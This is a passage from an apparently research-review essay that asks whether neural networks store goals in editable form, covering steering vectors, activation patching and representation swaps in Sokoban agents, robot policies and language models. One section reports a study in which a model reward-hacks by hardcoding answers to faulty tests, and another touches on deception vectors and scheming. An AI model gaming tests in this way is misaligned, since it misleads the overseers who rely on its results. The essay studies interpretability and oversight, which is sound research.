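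Their steering vector was a Function Vector, which is related to the difference of means. They found the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) whose outputs did the most to restore the task, and averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts. The vector used three heads for Qwen and one for Llama. They chose a layer and a strength on separate prompts, then ran the comparison on 64 new prompts for each model.

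They measured how far each edit raised the log-odds of the right answer against a fixed wrong one, as a share of the gain from a reference edit. The reference overwrote the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. It made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts, multiplying the odds by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. The other edits changed the chosen layer only:

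| Edit to the final token at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the steering vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking them to natural length removed almost all of their effect. In Qwen, close to 1/77 of the effect remained, as we would expect if the effect were proportional to the vector's length.

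Copying in the exact activation the model has at that place when it does the task properly achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. The steering vector must therefore work by some route other than recreating that activation. This result also limits what the failure at natural scale can show, because if the model's own activation isn't enough at that place, there was little reason to expect a vector of the same size to do better. The task may be represented at other tokens or assembled in later layers, and the earlier tokens still carried the shuffled examples. The researchers had also picked settings where a large vector worked well. A fairer test of natural-scale steering would use a layer where copying the activation does work.

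Shih and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what the large vector was doing. In the first, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted the added vector into a stored task, the effect should have persisted after the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. At those layers, unrelated vectors also affected the answers.

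In the second experiment, the models answered with one of two arbitrary labels, and the prompt specified which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. Reversing the assignment did not reverse the vector's effect. Part of the effect stayed tied to a particular label, whatever that label meant. If the vector had acted on a stored goal of giving the right answer, its effect should have depended on what the labels meant.

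The same researchers also tried a Function Vector on their state-tracking model, in which they had already found a small subspace that stores the current state. The vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for an edit to the subspace itself. The two edits differed more than these success rates suggest. The vector made a change about 2.2 times as large as the subspace edit did, and at most 13% of that change's squared length lay inside the subspace. The subspace edit also worked by addition, adding the part of the difference between two states' mean activations that lay in the subspace. Addition can evidently write a value that later computation uses, if the change has its natural size and is made in the right place.

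### Steering plans in Sokoban

The Sokoban experiments resemble the grid of rooms more closely. In this puzzle an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agents are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the agent's plan from this memory. One probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto a square, if at all, and another predicted which way it would next push a box off it. They then used the probes' weights as steering vectors in levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step,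 and added a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer route until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the longer route and still solved the level.

When Bush and colleagues added their vectors to the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is an average over five random vectors, whose success rates had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so testing only one might have given almost any baseline. Making their own vectors much weaker or much stronger also reduced the success rate.

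In another set of 200 levels, the unedited agent pushed the nearest box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, blocking its own way to the box at the far end. It solved none of these levels. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed.

These edits preserve skill and affect whole episodes, which is more than the lexical experiment shows. But the agent is still putting boxes on targets. The edits change its plan, which depends on both the goal and the layout, like the value "the target is in the west" in the grid of rooms. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in most cases, an agent that had been made to follow a poor plan formed a better one and followed it once the vector was no longer added. The edit had therefore left intact whatever makes one plan better than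 another for this agent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in a simpler form. Individual channels of the memory, each with one activation per square of the board, represent moving either a box or the agent in one direction. Editing these channels directly made the agent switch to a chosen action at the next step more often than editing along a probe's direction did. For box movement, the channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it, which could also happen with a probe for a goal.

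Their account of how the agent builds a plan suggests why no vector replaced its goal. Some of the network's weights start path segments beside boxes and targets, and others extend these segments until they meet. The aim of getting boxes to targets seems to be built into this process. This is unsurprising, because the agent never had any other aim and so didn't need to store one separately. Eight channels mark things on the board, mostly targets, but changing those channels would change where the agent believes the targets are.

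The agent's preference for short routes does not seem to be stored separately. The researchers set up a level in which a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 squares were both partly drawn in the agent's memory, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the agent took the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they are usually the first to be completed. This preference fits goal reductionism rather well, even though the agent's plans are easy to edit.

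### Steering a language model away from cheating

Tests of persona vectors, the obvious example in language models, mostly measure style. Following earlier work on these vectors, Heyman and Vandeputte used one automatic judge to rate whether a response showed the desired attribute and another to rate its coherence. A model can score well on both with a single coherent reply that sounds sycophantic or malicious, even if it isn't pursuing a goal.

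Meek and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve, in runs of up to 120 turns. They gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in special answers for the faulty tests. The unedited model cheated on 27% of these problems. It also solved 75% of the original problems, which served as a check on its skill.

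They compared ordinary addition with an edit called capping. If p is the dot product of the activation with a direction v of length 1, the two edits have these effects:

addition: p′ = p + s

capping: p′ = min(p, τ)

Addition shifts every token's activation by the same amount s, whereas capping changes only the activations whose value along the direction exceeds the threshold τ, lowering that value to τ. Capping therefore never moves the value outside the range the model reaches without intervention.

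Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of skill. Adding a vector that the researchers had optimised directly worked best, as the model never cheated and solved 82% of the original problems. Simply giving the model written principles against cheating reduced the rate to 2%, although the researchers expect such instructions to become less effective in long runs.

So the edit changed the model's behaviour on long tasks without reducing its skill, but it is less clear whether it changed a goal. The model was trying to solve programming problems both before and after the edit, and cheating may only have been a means to that end. The vector might have changed the model's goal from passing the tests to meeting the specification, or it might have stopped the model from developing the idea of a workaround. The researchers trained the optimised vectors to make cheating sentences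 less likely and a few short, honest statements more likely, which suggests the second explanation.

The difference-of-means vector for cheating evidently concerns more than programming. The strongest evidence comes from an unrelated task, in which the researchers asked the model for short stories whose main character would suffer for answering a question honestly. Adding the vector made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them somewhat more honest. But because the vector affects both the model's own conduct and its characters' lies, it could just as well represent the concept of deception as a motive to deceive.

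### What each outcome implies

In the grid of rooms, the best outcome would be a vector that meets all four demands on an edit and is no larger than the lamp's own effect. It would show that a small change at a known place is enough to redirect the whole system, which goal reductionism gives little reason to expect. It would still not distinguish a general goal slot from a selector between two sets of habits, and the tester would have to check that no red target remained. Of the additive edits described so far, Srivastava and Aqlan's edit to layer 8 of OpenVLA comes nearest to changing a goal, since it usually switched the robot to a different task. How much evidence it gives about a slot depends partly on how the vector's size compares with the change that a new instruction makes.

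If the vector works only when it is many times larger than any natural change in the activations, the network can be pushed in that direction, which is useful for control but is very weak evidence about where the goal is stored. A push that strong could tip a set of habits towards the blue ball as easily as it could overwrite a separately stored goal. Before ruling out a separately stored goal, the tester can plot success against the vector's scale, α. A network with a discrete target should switch fairly sharply from one ball to the other as α increases, while a general bias towards the blue ball should grow in proportion to α. A sharp switch is only suggestive, because the network's choice of action can have a threshold even without a separately stored goal.

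The result is hardest to interpret when the vector fails at every strength. The tester may have picked the wrong place, or the network may encode "blue" differently in each layout, so that no single direction captures it. Copying the entire activation from a blue-lamp run into the same place helps tell these apart. If the agent then goes to the blue ball, the target is there and the averaged vector missed it. If the copy also fails, as it did in the lexical experiment, whatever that place holds about the target isn't enough by itself to redirect the agent, and the tester has to look elsewhere.

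## Patching in activations recorded in another context

Adding a vector leaves the old target in place, while activation patching overwrites it with an activation that the same network computed at the same location on a different input. Because the network produced this activation itself, the experimenter doesn't need to tune its strength.

In the grid of rooms, with a blue lamp in the donor run and a red lamp in the recipient run, the replacement is

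h_recipient(ℓ, p) ← h_donor(ℓ, p)

at a chosen layer ℓ and position p. The edit succeeds if the agent then fetches the blue ball from wherever it lies in the recipient's own layout.

### Choosing donors and recipients

The simplest pair of runs uses the same layout under both lamps, so that only the goal differs. Such pairs are good for finding where in the network the lamp's colour matters, but they don't show what the pasted activation encodes. If the blue ball is in the west, an activation that encodes "fetch blue", "the target is in the west" or "step left" will send the recipient west.

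Telling these apart requires a donor run in a different layout. Suppose the blue ball lay in the north in the donor run, while the recipient has the red ball in the east and the blue ball in the west:

| What the patch carried | Where the recipient goes |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | East |
| The goal of fetching the blue ball | West |
| The target's location, or a decision about where to go | North |
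| The goal together with the donor's map | North |

Only a walk to the west is evidence of retargeting.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports a test with crossed pairs like this on networks that control robot arms. In one pair, the donor's instruction was to pick up a banana and the recipient's was to pick up an apple, and the fruits' positions were swapped between the two scenes, so without a patch both arms reach for the same spot. A patch that carries a location should change nothing, while a patch that carries the choice of object should send the recipient's arm to the other side. At the word naming the object, the early-to-middle layers determined which object the arm reached for. In the middle-to-late layers, text tokens carried the location to reach for. Patching only the later layers could therefore have redirected the arm without changing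 the choice of object.

They measured each patch by how far it moved the arm's planned path:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / |τ_ref − τ_o|²

Here τ_o is the recipient's path without a patch, τ_patch is its path with one, and τ_ref is the path it plans when the instruction itself names the other object. E is 0 if the patch doesn't shift the path along the direction from τ_o to τ_ref, and 1 if it shifts it the full distance. The measure ignores sideways movement, so an arm could score 1 and still miss the fruit. The researchers also patched only the first moment of each episode, so their results show where the arm initially heads but not whether it gets there.

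A tester should also run each patch in reverse, copying activations from a red-lamp run into a blue-lamp run. If the agent heads for blue balls whenever it loses the stored target colour, any patch that destroys that colour will look like successful retargeting from red to blue. The reverse patch will fail, because the agent will still head for blue balls instead of red ones.

The choice of token position matters as much as the choice of layer, and a probe does not reliably show which position to patch. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested where in a prompt a probe could identify the current task, and where the activations could restore that task when patched into a prompt without examples. The probe worked throughout the prompt, but patching worked only with activations from certain tokens. It is therefore better to try many positions than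 only those where the probe is most accurate.

### How a wide patch copies a finished plan

Patches that cover more layers and positions are more likely to work, but their success is weaker evidence that the network stores its goal separately. In the extreme case, overwriting every layer at the token that produces the action will yield the donor's action regardless of the network's structure.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded activations from a robot policy called π0.5 during one task, then pasted them in at every step while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The patch overwrote two layers of the component that generates movements, at all 50 of its action positions. The robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. A test on a real arm moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm still reached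 for the recorded position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing. The patch evidently carried a route through space, not a goal that the robot could apply to the scene in front of it. Two other policies followed the recorded path much less often, at 52.1% and 57.0%.

### Request patching

The early positive result concerns questions about short texts. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, built 15 sets of prompts, each of which combined a context with a request. The context might be a story about a vet called Christopher in Valencia, and the request might be to name the city. Their donors and recipients had different stories and could have different questions, so each patch had three distinguishable outcomes. They replaced the residual stream at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time. In the language model Pythia-2.8b,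 the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Question answered | Story used |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Recipient's | Recipient's |
| 15 to 16 | Donor's | Recipient's |
| After 27 | Donor's | Donor's |

For example, if the donor asked for the city and the recipient's story took place in Paris, a patch in the middle layers made the model answer "Paris", even though the recipient's question was about something else. The patched model was as accurate as it was on ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor called this effect request patching. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model reliably succeeded without a patch. In 98 of these, a patch at the best layer gave the right answer at least 70% of its usual probability. The main exception was a pattern-copying task in large models. The patch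 also worked when the donor's question came before its story and the recipient's came after, so it was not just copying the text's format.

In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor then compared how the later layers behaved after a patch and on an ordinary prompt that joined the same story and question. The components' contributions and attention patterns differed by less than 12%, which is good evidence of downstream use. But the components that retrieved the answer changed with superficial details of the prompt. For instance, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco. The request could be replaced, as we would expect under goal realism, but the components that carried it out looked more like the context-triggered habits of goal reductionism, so evidence of one apparently doesn't rule out the other.

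A pasted request can also override text that is still in the prompt. The researchers added sentences that pushed Pythia-12b towards naming the wrong city, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Pasting in the request from a single trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. In a harder case, the added sentences happened to name the right city, so pasting in the trusted request changed almost nothing. Only the reverse patch, from the suspect prompt into the trusted one, could reveal that the model had been following the added text. It did so for 29% of these prompts, but it also raised a false alarm for 21% of prompts with a harmless addition.

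These requests are very modest goals, since the model fulfils each one by producing a single word. It doesn't have to pursue the goal over many steps or work around an obstacle.

### From requests to predicates and programs

Later work has patched fewer activations and used longer tasks. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of objects and asked for one of a certain kind, such as the fruit. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a query vector, which encodes what to look for, with a key vector from each earlier token. The researchers took a prompt asking for a fruit and copied only its query vectors, in fewer than 2% of the model's heads, into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86.3% of the time, but never did so when they patched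 the same number of random heads. The patch worked 80% of the time even when the first prompt's list contained no fruit, so it can't have been carrying an answer.

Adding the query vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases, which partly matches the combinable goals that Abel and Ho describe. Patching a single head often had too little effect because the other heads counteracted the change.

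When the question came before the list, the success rate fell to nearly zero, because the model marked each item as a match or not while reading it and at the end only had to look for the mark. Sen Sharma and colleagues confirmed this by transplanting the mark to an unrelated item, which the model then chose. The same could happen in the grid of rooms, where an agent that sees the lamp before it looks around might mark the red ball on its map and no longer need the colour. Patching the colour would then work early in the run and fail later, so a tester should record when the goal arrives as well as where the patch goes.

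Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to whole programs in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They let a model read a description of the program it should write, then blocked its access to the description, so that it had to work from the activations at the standard closing words of the prompt. The strongest coding models could still write correct programs. The researchers then edited these activations to change the request. For example, to turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into a request for their product, they averaged the difference between the two requests' activations over several programming languages and added it to the activations of the prompt being edited. They left that prompt's programming language out of the average, so the edit could not contain a finished program.

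The edited models usually wrote a program that computed the new function in the original language and passed six tests. Separate edits for the function and the language also worked together in a prompt that specified neither, although adding a choice between iteration and recursion made success much rarer. These edits covered many layers and positions, so a wide edit can be specific if the donors vary in everything except the goal. The experiments used only models and tasks already known to have a usable stored request, so they don't show how common such requests are.

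### A language model in a grid world

Patching has been much less successful in language models that act as agents. Arghal and colleagues patched gpt-oss-20b as it navigated 7 × 7 grids, using activations recorded on a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. They kept only pairs of grids in which no move was optimal in both and the unpatched model chose an optimal move in each. They then patched layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, in both directions and at four sites: the whole description of the grid, the altered squares, and the tokens just before and just after the model's reasoning. None of these 456 patches changed the model's move. Patching all the layers at once always changed it, although according to the paper's main text this worked only at the tokens describing the grid and the token just before the move. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where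 the patch should have made no difference.

Neither the failures nor the successes show much about goals. Moving the goal square changes the model's belief about where the goal is, but not its goal of reaching that square. Some of the single-layer patches also couldn't have worked. The model has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if the count starts from zero, and changing activations at the grid's tokens there can't affect the move. The all-layer patches were almost certain to work, because overwriting every layer at the token before the move imposes the donor's output, and doing the same at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the donor's grid. Patches that cover an intermediate number of layers, such as five or ten adjacent ones, are more informative.

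Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the model's written reasoning, forced it to choose a move at once, and edited the activations of up to 12 reasoning tokens just before the interruption:

| Edit to the window of reasoning tokens | Model chose the intended move |
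|---|---|
| Steering vector for a move | 3.6% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Donor's values in a small subspace | 0% |
| Donor's activations for the whole window, best layer | 20.8% |

The whole-window patch changed the move in 25.0% of pairs, and about five in six of those changes were to the donor's move. With three alternative moves, random disruption should produce the donor's move in only about a third of changes, so the patch did transfer something. But it was no more disruptive than skipping one attention or perceptron module, which changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases. These percentages are what 5, 6 and 7 out of 24 would give, so the samples may have been small. With 5 successes in 24, the true rate of switching to the donor's move could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

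The researchers chose this window because a classifier could read from it how settled the model's choice was. That is different from which move the model favours, so the failure of steering there is not very surprising. Okcu and colleagues also cite evidence from weight editing that finding where a network stores something is a poor guide to changing it. They had no steering direction known to work in this model, and they don't conclude that the window is irrelevant to the model's choice.

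Changing the written reasoning had a far larger effect. In 396 cases, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much they transplanted, and the move from the original prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to it every time when its confidence in the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that confidence was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

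### Whether the written context carries the goal

These results may mean that a language model agent's goal is stored mainly in the text, which the model rereads when necessary. Patching a few activations would then fail because the model could recover the old goal from the text.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, observed this kind of recovery for a belief rather than a goal. They gave a model a written history of objects swapping places, then replaced its activations for the last swap with activations from a different history. When the model had to answer immediately, it reported locations that fitted the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% after a sham edit. It could still correctly report what the text said about the last swap. When they let the model reason before answering, it went back over the written history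 and undid the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

The architecture may influence whether a network stores a request. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on an artificial version of their programming task. One could look back only eight tokens, and edits to its stored function and language succeeded in 99% of trials. The other could look back over the whole prompt and predicted its training data equally well, but the same edits succeeded in only 9% of trials. When the researchers hid the description from the second network, it could hardly perform even the original task, presumably because it had always been able to look up the description in the prompt and so had not needed to store it.

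The experiments on gpt-oss-20b support this reading less than they seem to. The comparison between text and activations was uneven because changing a sentence changes its tokens' activations at every layer, while the patches changed 12 tokens at one layer. The donors also had the same goal as the recipients, to fetch the key and reach the goal square, and differed only in their next move. The transplanted reasoning probably also carried beliefs about the grid. Before the model settled on a move, about 68% of its sentences were about reading the grid, so text from another decision would often have described the agent as standing somewhere else.

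The text strongly influences the choice but does not fully determine it. Some of the choice forms in the activations before the model puts it into words. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could identify the sentence in which the model committed to its move. In almost all of them, the model would already have chosen the same move if forced to answer earlier, typically 523 tokens before it wrote the commitment.

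A direct test would patch in the donor's goal and block the agent's access to the words that state the old one. If a patch that had failed now succeeds, it had failed because the agent was rereading the old goal. If the agent has no goal once it loses access to the text, the goal was stored only there. A goal in the prompt is separable in an obvious sense, since anyone can rewrite the prompt, but this doesn't support the argument about scheming, which concerns goals that training has built into the network.

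### Interpreting narrow success, wide-only success and failure

The most informative positive result would be that patching one layer at a few positions, with donors from other layouts, makes the agent pursue the donor's goal through its own surroundings for a whole episode. Request patching comes close, except in the length of the episode. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels in Mini and colleagues' maze network is also a narrow patch, but it may change a belief rather than a goal. A full success would show that a small part of the network's state fixes the goal and that the rest of the network can use a new value. It couldn't show that this part can hold a goal the network has never had, because every donor must already be pursuing the goal it supplies. If a lasting goal never varies between runs, no donor with a different goal exists.

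If only patches covering many layers and positions work, the goal may be stored in many copies, or the patch may be replacing the agent's entire internal state. The tester can shrink the patch, dropping layers and positions until it stops working, and check at each size whether the agent goes to the blue ball in its own layout or to the place where the ball was in the donor run.

A failed patch at a few layers is weak evidence, and a second failure at the same layers adds little. For instance, *STAGE* (2026) describes 100 patches at layer 16 of OpenVLA, which moved the robot's action closer to the donor's in only 37% of cases. Srivastava and Aqlan's edits had also failed at that layer, although they worked at an earlier one.

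A full sweep over layers and groups of positions could give stronger evidence against a separable goal. In Pythia-2.8b, patches had no effect at some layers and copied the donor's answer at others, but at layers in between, they made the model answer the donor's request using the recipient's story. If such a sweep of another network produced only the recipient's own behaviour or exact copies of the donor's, that would suggest that the network never stores its goal separately from its representation of the situation.

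## Swapping in the representation of a different target

Copying a whole activation from a blue-lamp run also copies information about that run's walls, and adding a vector to a red-lamp run may not fully remove the representation of the red lamp. A representation swap should avoid both problems by changing only the part of the activation that encodes the target, which leaves the recipient run's information about its own rooms intact. A successful swap is therefore better evidence of a separately stored target than a successful activation patch or added vector. But the experimenter first has to find the part of the activation that encodes the target.

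### The projection formula

Suppose the target occupies a subspace U, and let P be the matrix that projects an activation onto U, keeping the part that lies inside U and discarding the rest. The swap is

h′ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old and μ_new are the average activations under the old target and the new one. Subtracting Pμ_old removes the old target's typical value, and adding Pμ_new writes the new one. Whatever lies at right angles to U stays as it was.

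In a layer with only two activations, the target might lie along the direction u = (0.8, 0.6), with a value of −5 for red and 5 for blue, and the number of nearby walls along w = (−0.6, 0.8). An agent with a red lamp and 15 walls nearby would have the activations −5u + 15w = (−13, 9). If the red-lamp runs used for the averages had 10 walls nearby on average and the blue-lamp runs had 5, the average activations would be (−10, 5) and (1, 7), which differ by (11, 2). The part of this difference that lies along u is 11 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 10, so the swap adds 10u = (8, 6).

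| Edit | Activations | Target value | Walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−13, 9) | −5 (red) | 15 |
| Add the whole difference | (−2, 11) | 5 (blue) | 10 |
| Copy a blue-lamp run with 5 walls | (1, 7) | 5 (blue) | 5 |
| Swap along u only | (−5, 15) | 5 (blue) | 15 |

Only the swap gets both entries right. Replacing a single activation wouldn't have worked either, because each activation depends on both the target and the number of walls. Copying just the first activation from the blue-lamp run gives (1, 9), which decodes to a target of 6.2 and a wall count of 6.6.

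The formula still moves every run by the same amount within U, so a run whose target is already blue would end up at 15 instead of 5. A variant takes the new value from a single donor run:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

This swap is activation patching restricted to U. It replaces the recipient's value with the donor's, whether or not the recipient's value was typical, and changes nothing if the two values already match.

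The experimenter can also find U quickly by taking the span of the differences between the targets' average activations, which has at most k − 1 dimensions for k targets. The activations differ along the directions in this span, but later layers may not use all of them.

### Interchange interventions and learned alignments

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed learning the subspace from the effects of swaps. Their method begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For the grid of rooms, the algorithm might store the lamp's colour, find the ball of that colour on the map and step towards it. An interchange intervention sets one variable to the value it takes on a different input and lets the rest of the computation run. Intervening on "colour" in the algorithm gives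 a predicted step, which is compared with the step the network takes after the same intervention on its matching part. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two steps agree.

The result of a swap can depend on which directions are swapped, as a tiny network shows. The network computes whether two inputs are both 1, and its two hidden activations hold those inputs rotated by 20 degrees. An output above zero means "yes". Geiger and colleagues took the inputs (0, 1) and replaced the first hidden activation with its value for (1, 1). If that activation stood for the first input, the output should have become "yes", but it was about −0.26. When they rotated the activations back by 20 degrees and swapped the first coordinate instead, the output became "yes". The network had stored the first input separately, but in a direction that combined both neurons.

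Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen. At each step it rotates the activations of both runs, copies the first few coordinates from donor to recipient and rotates back. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method assumes each variable has a subspace at right angles to the others, with one more for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

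Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. At the first layer, the best alignment predicted the outcome of every swap, while the best one that used whole neurons scored 0.73. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. However, the search couldn't fit every algorithm. It scored about 0.5, which is chance, for one that only stored the first object.

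A subspace can store two variables even when it appears to store one. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another seemed to store whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "car", and swapping this relation worked every time. But a second rotation split the subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 or more, so the model had stored the two words and not yet their relation. The equality subspace in the small network didn't split this way.

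The same check would help with goals. A subspace that seems to hold "the target is in the west" may contain the target's colour and the balls' positions separately, in which case the experimenter can swap the colour alone. As with full patches, some donors need to come from different layouts, or the search may find a subspace that holds the target's location instead of its colour.

### An editable state in a language model

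Shih and colleagues ran the most thorough test of downstream use, with a task in which a successful swap has a known consequence at the next step. A language model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. The state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that supply the rules for updating the bit.

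The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these running states. At the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, they changed the bit's internal encoding but left the written token unchanged. They applied the projection formula at layer 12, using a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space, built from differences between average activations. If s is the written state, s̃ is the same state with the bit flipped, and m(s) is the next move given s, then a model that computes from the edited value should output m(s̃) rather than m(s). They scored only cases where these two moves differ.

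| Test on new examples | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next state follows from the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same after an edit of equal rank in a random subspace, or outside U | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Lead of the move actually given over a different move | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Conflicting donor: model follows the current move | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Conflicting donor: model follows the donor's continuation | 0.20 | 0.10 |

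Replacing the token's whole activation with the average for s̃ worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit. Without the edit, the models predicted the next bit correctly in roughly 80 to 90% of cases, so they used the edited state about as reliably as one they had computed.

In the changed-move test (third row of the table), the researchers held the edited state fixed and varied the next move. The model's prediction changed to suit the move. If the edit had simply pushed the model towards one answer, the model would have given that answer whatever the move.

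The conflicting-continuation test used a new value from a single donor run in which the state s̃ had really occurred. Each donor's next bit differed from the one that s̃ and the recipient's move should produce. If the edit had carried over the donor's upcoming answer along with its state, the model would have repeated that answer, but it mostly applied the recipient's move instead. Because each value came from a single run, the result also shows that the edit doesn't depend on averaging.

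Both tests succeeded in a second model, Mistral-7B, where the next state followed the edit in 93% of cases for Q8 and 94% for D8. On the changed-move and conflicting-donor tests, the expected answer led the alternative by 0.84 to 0.89.

In those tests, the researchers supplied the correct running states up to the edit. They also had Qwen write its own states and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit. In these runs, the edit set the next state in 66% of cases for Q8 and 90% for D8, and the final answer matched the edited state in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8. The model writes each new state into the text and can read it at the next step, so it is less surprising that the edit's effect lasted to the final answer.

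Training had created this register. The researchers ran the same test on the original Qwen model and on one fine-tuned with the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in all three models, because the bit was the token's literal content. But only the model trained to write running states used the edited value. The other two scored about one half, which is chance. This suggests that they weren't tracking the hidden bit at all, because a model that tracked it and ignored the edit would have scored close to zero. The comparison shows that training a model to write out states can produce an editable register, but not how often ordinary training does so.

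The register had even fewer dimensions than the edit, with one enough for Q8 and two for D8. In D8, the direction along which the averages varied most was not the one that mattered, and an edit along it alone failed. A tester who tries only the leading direction could therefore miss a variable that a slightly larger subspace would capture.

How the model read the register also varied. In Q8, cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, no single connection accounted for more than about a quarter of the effect, and cutting a chosen set of four removed 69%. A compact variable can evidently feed a widely distributed computation, so finding distributed computation downstream is not evidence against a slot.

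The Function Vector succeeded nearly as often on Q8, but the change it made lay mostly outside the register. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't rule out that later layers converted the change into the register's format.

The register holds how far a sequence has progressed, so in the formula a(t) = F(g, b(t)) it belongs to b. The experiment shows that a small subspace can hold a value that later computation uses correctly. Nobody has yet run the same two tests on a goal, with one edited target and a changing map.

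### Concept swaps in Claude

Experiments on a large production model have swapped representations that are more like goals, though with looser controls. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then edited groups of these features in the original model.

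Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", so the later step of finding a state's capital also worked for the swapped-in state. They demonstrated this on one prompt and give no success rate. Some similar swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

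In the poetry experiment, the edited representation is more like a target, and Lindsey and colleagues measured how often the edit worked. When Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", often become active at the line break before it. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line also changed to lead up to that word. For example, a line about books stacked to the ceiling became one about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". In the case where they tried the edit at other tokens, it had no effect at those tokens.

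One of the lines counted as a success ends in "hare", although the injected word was "rabbit". The success count may therefore be slightly too high, but the substitution also suggests that the features represented the animal and not just the word's spelling.

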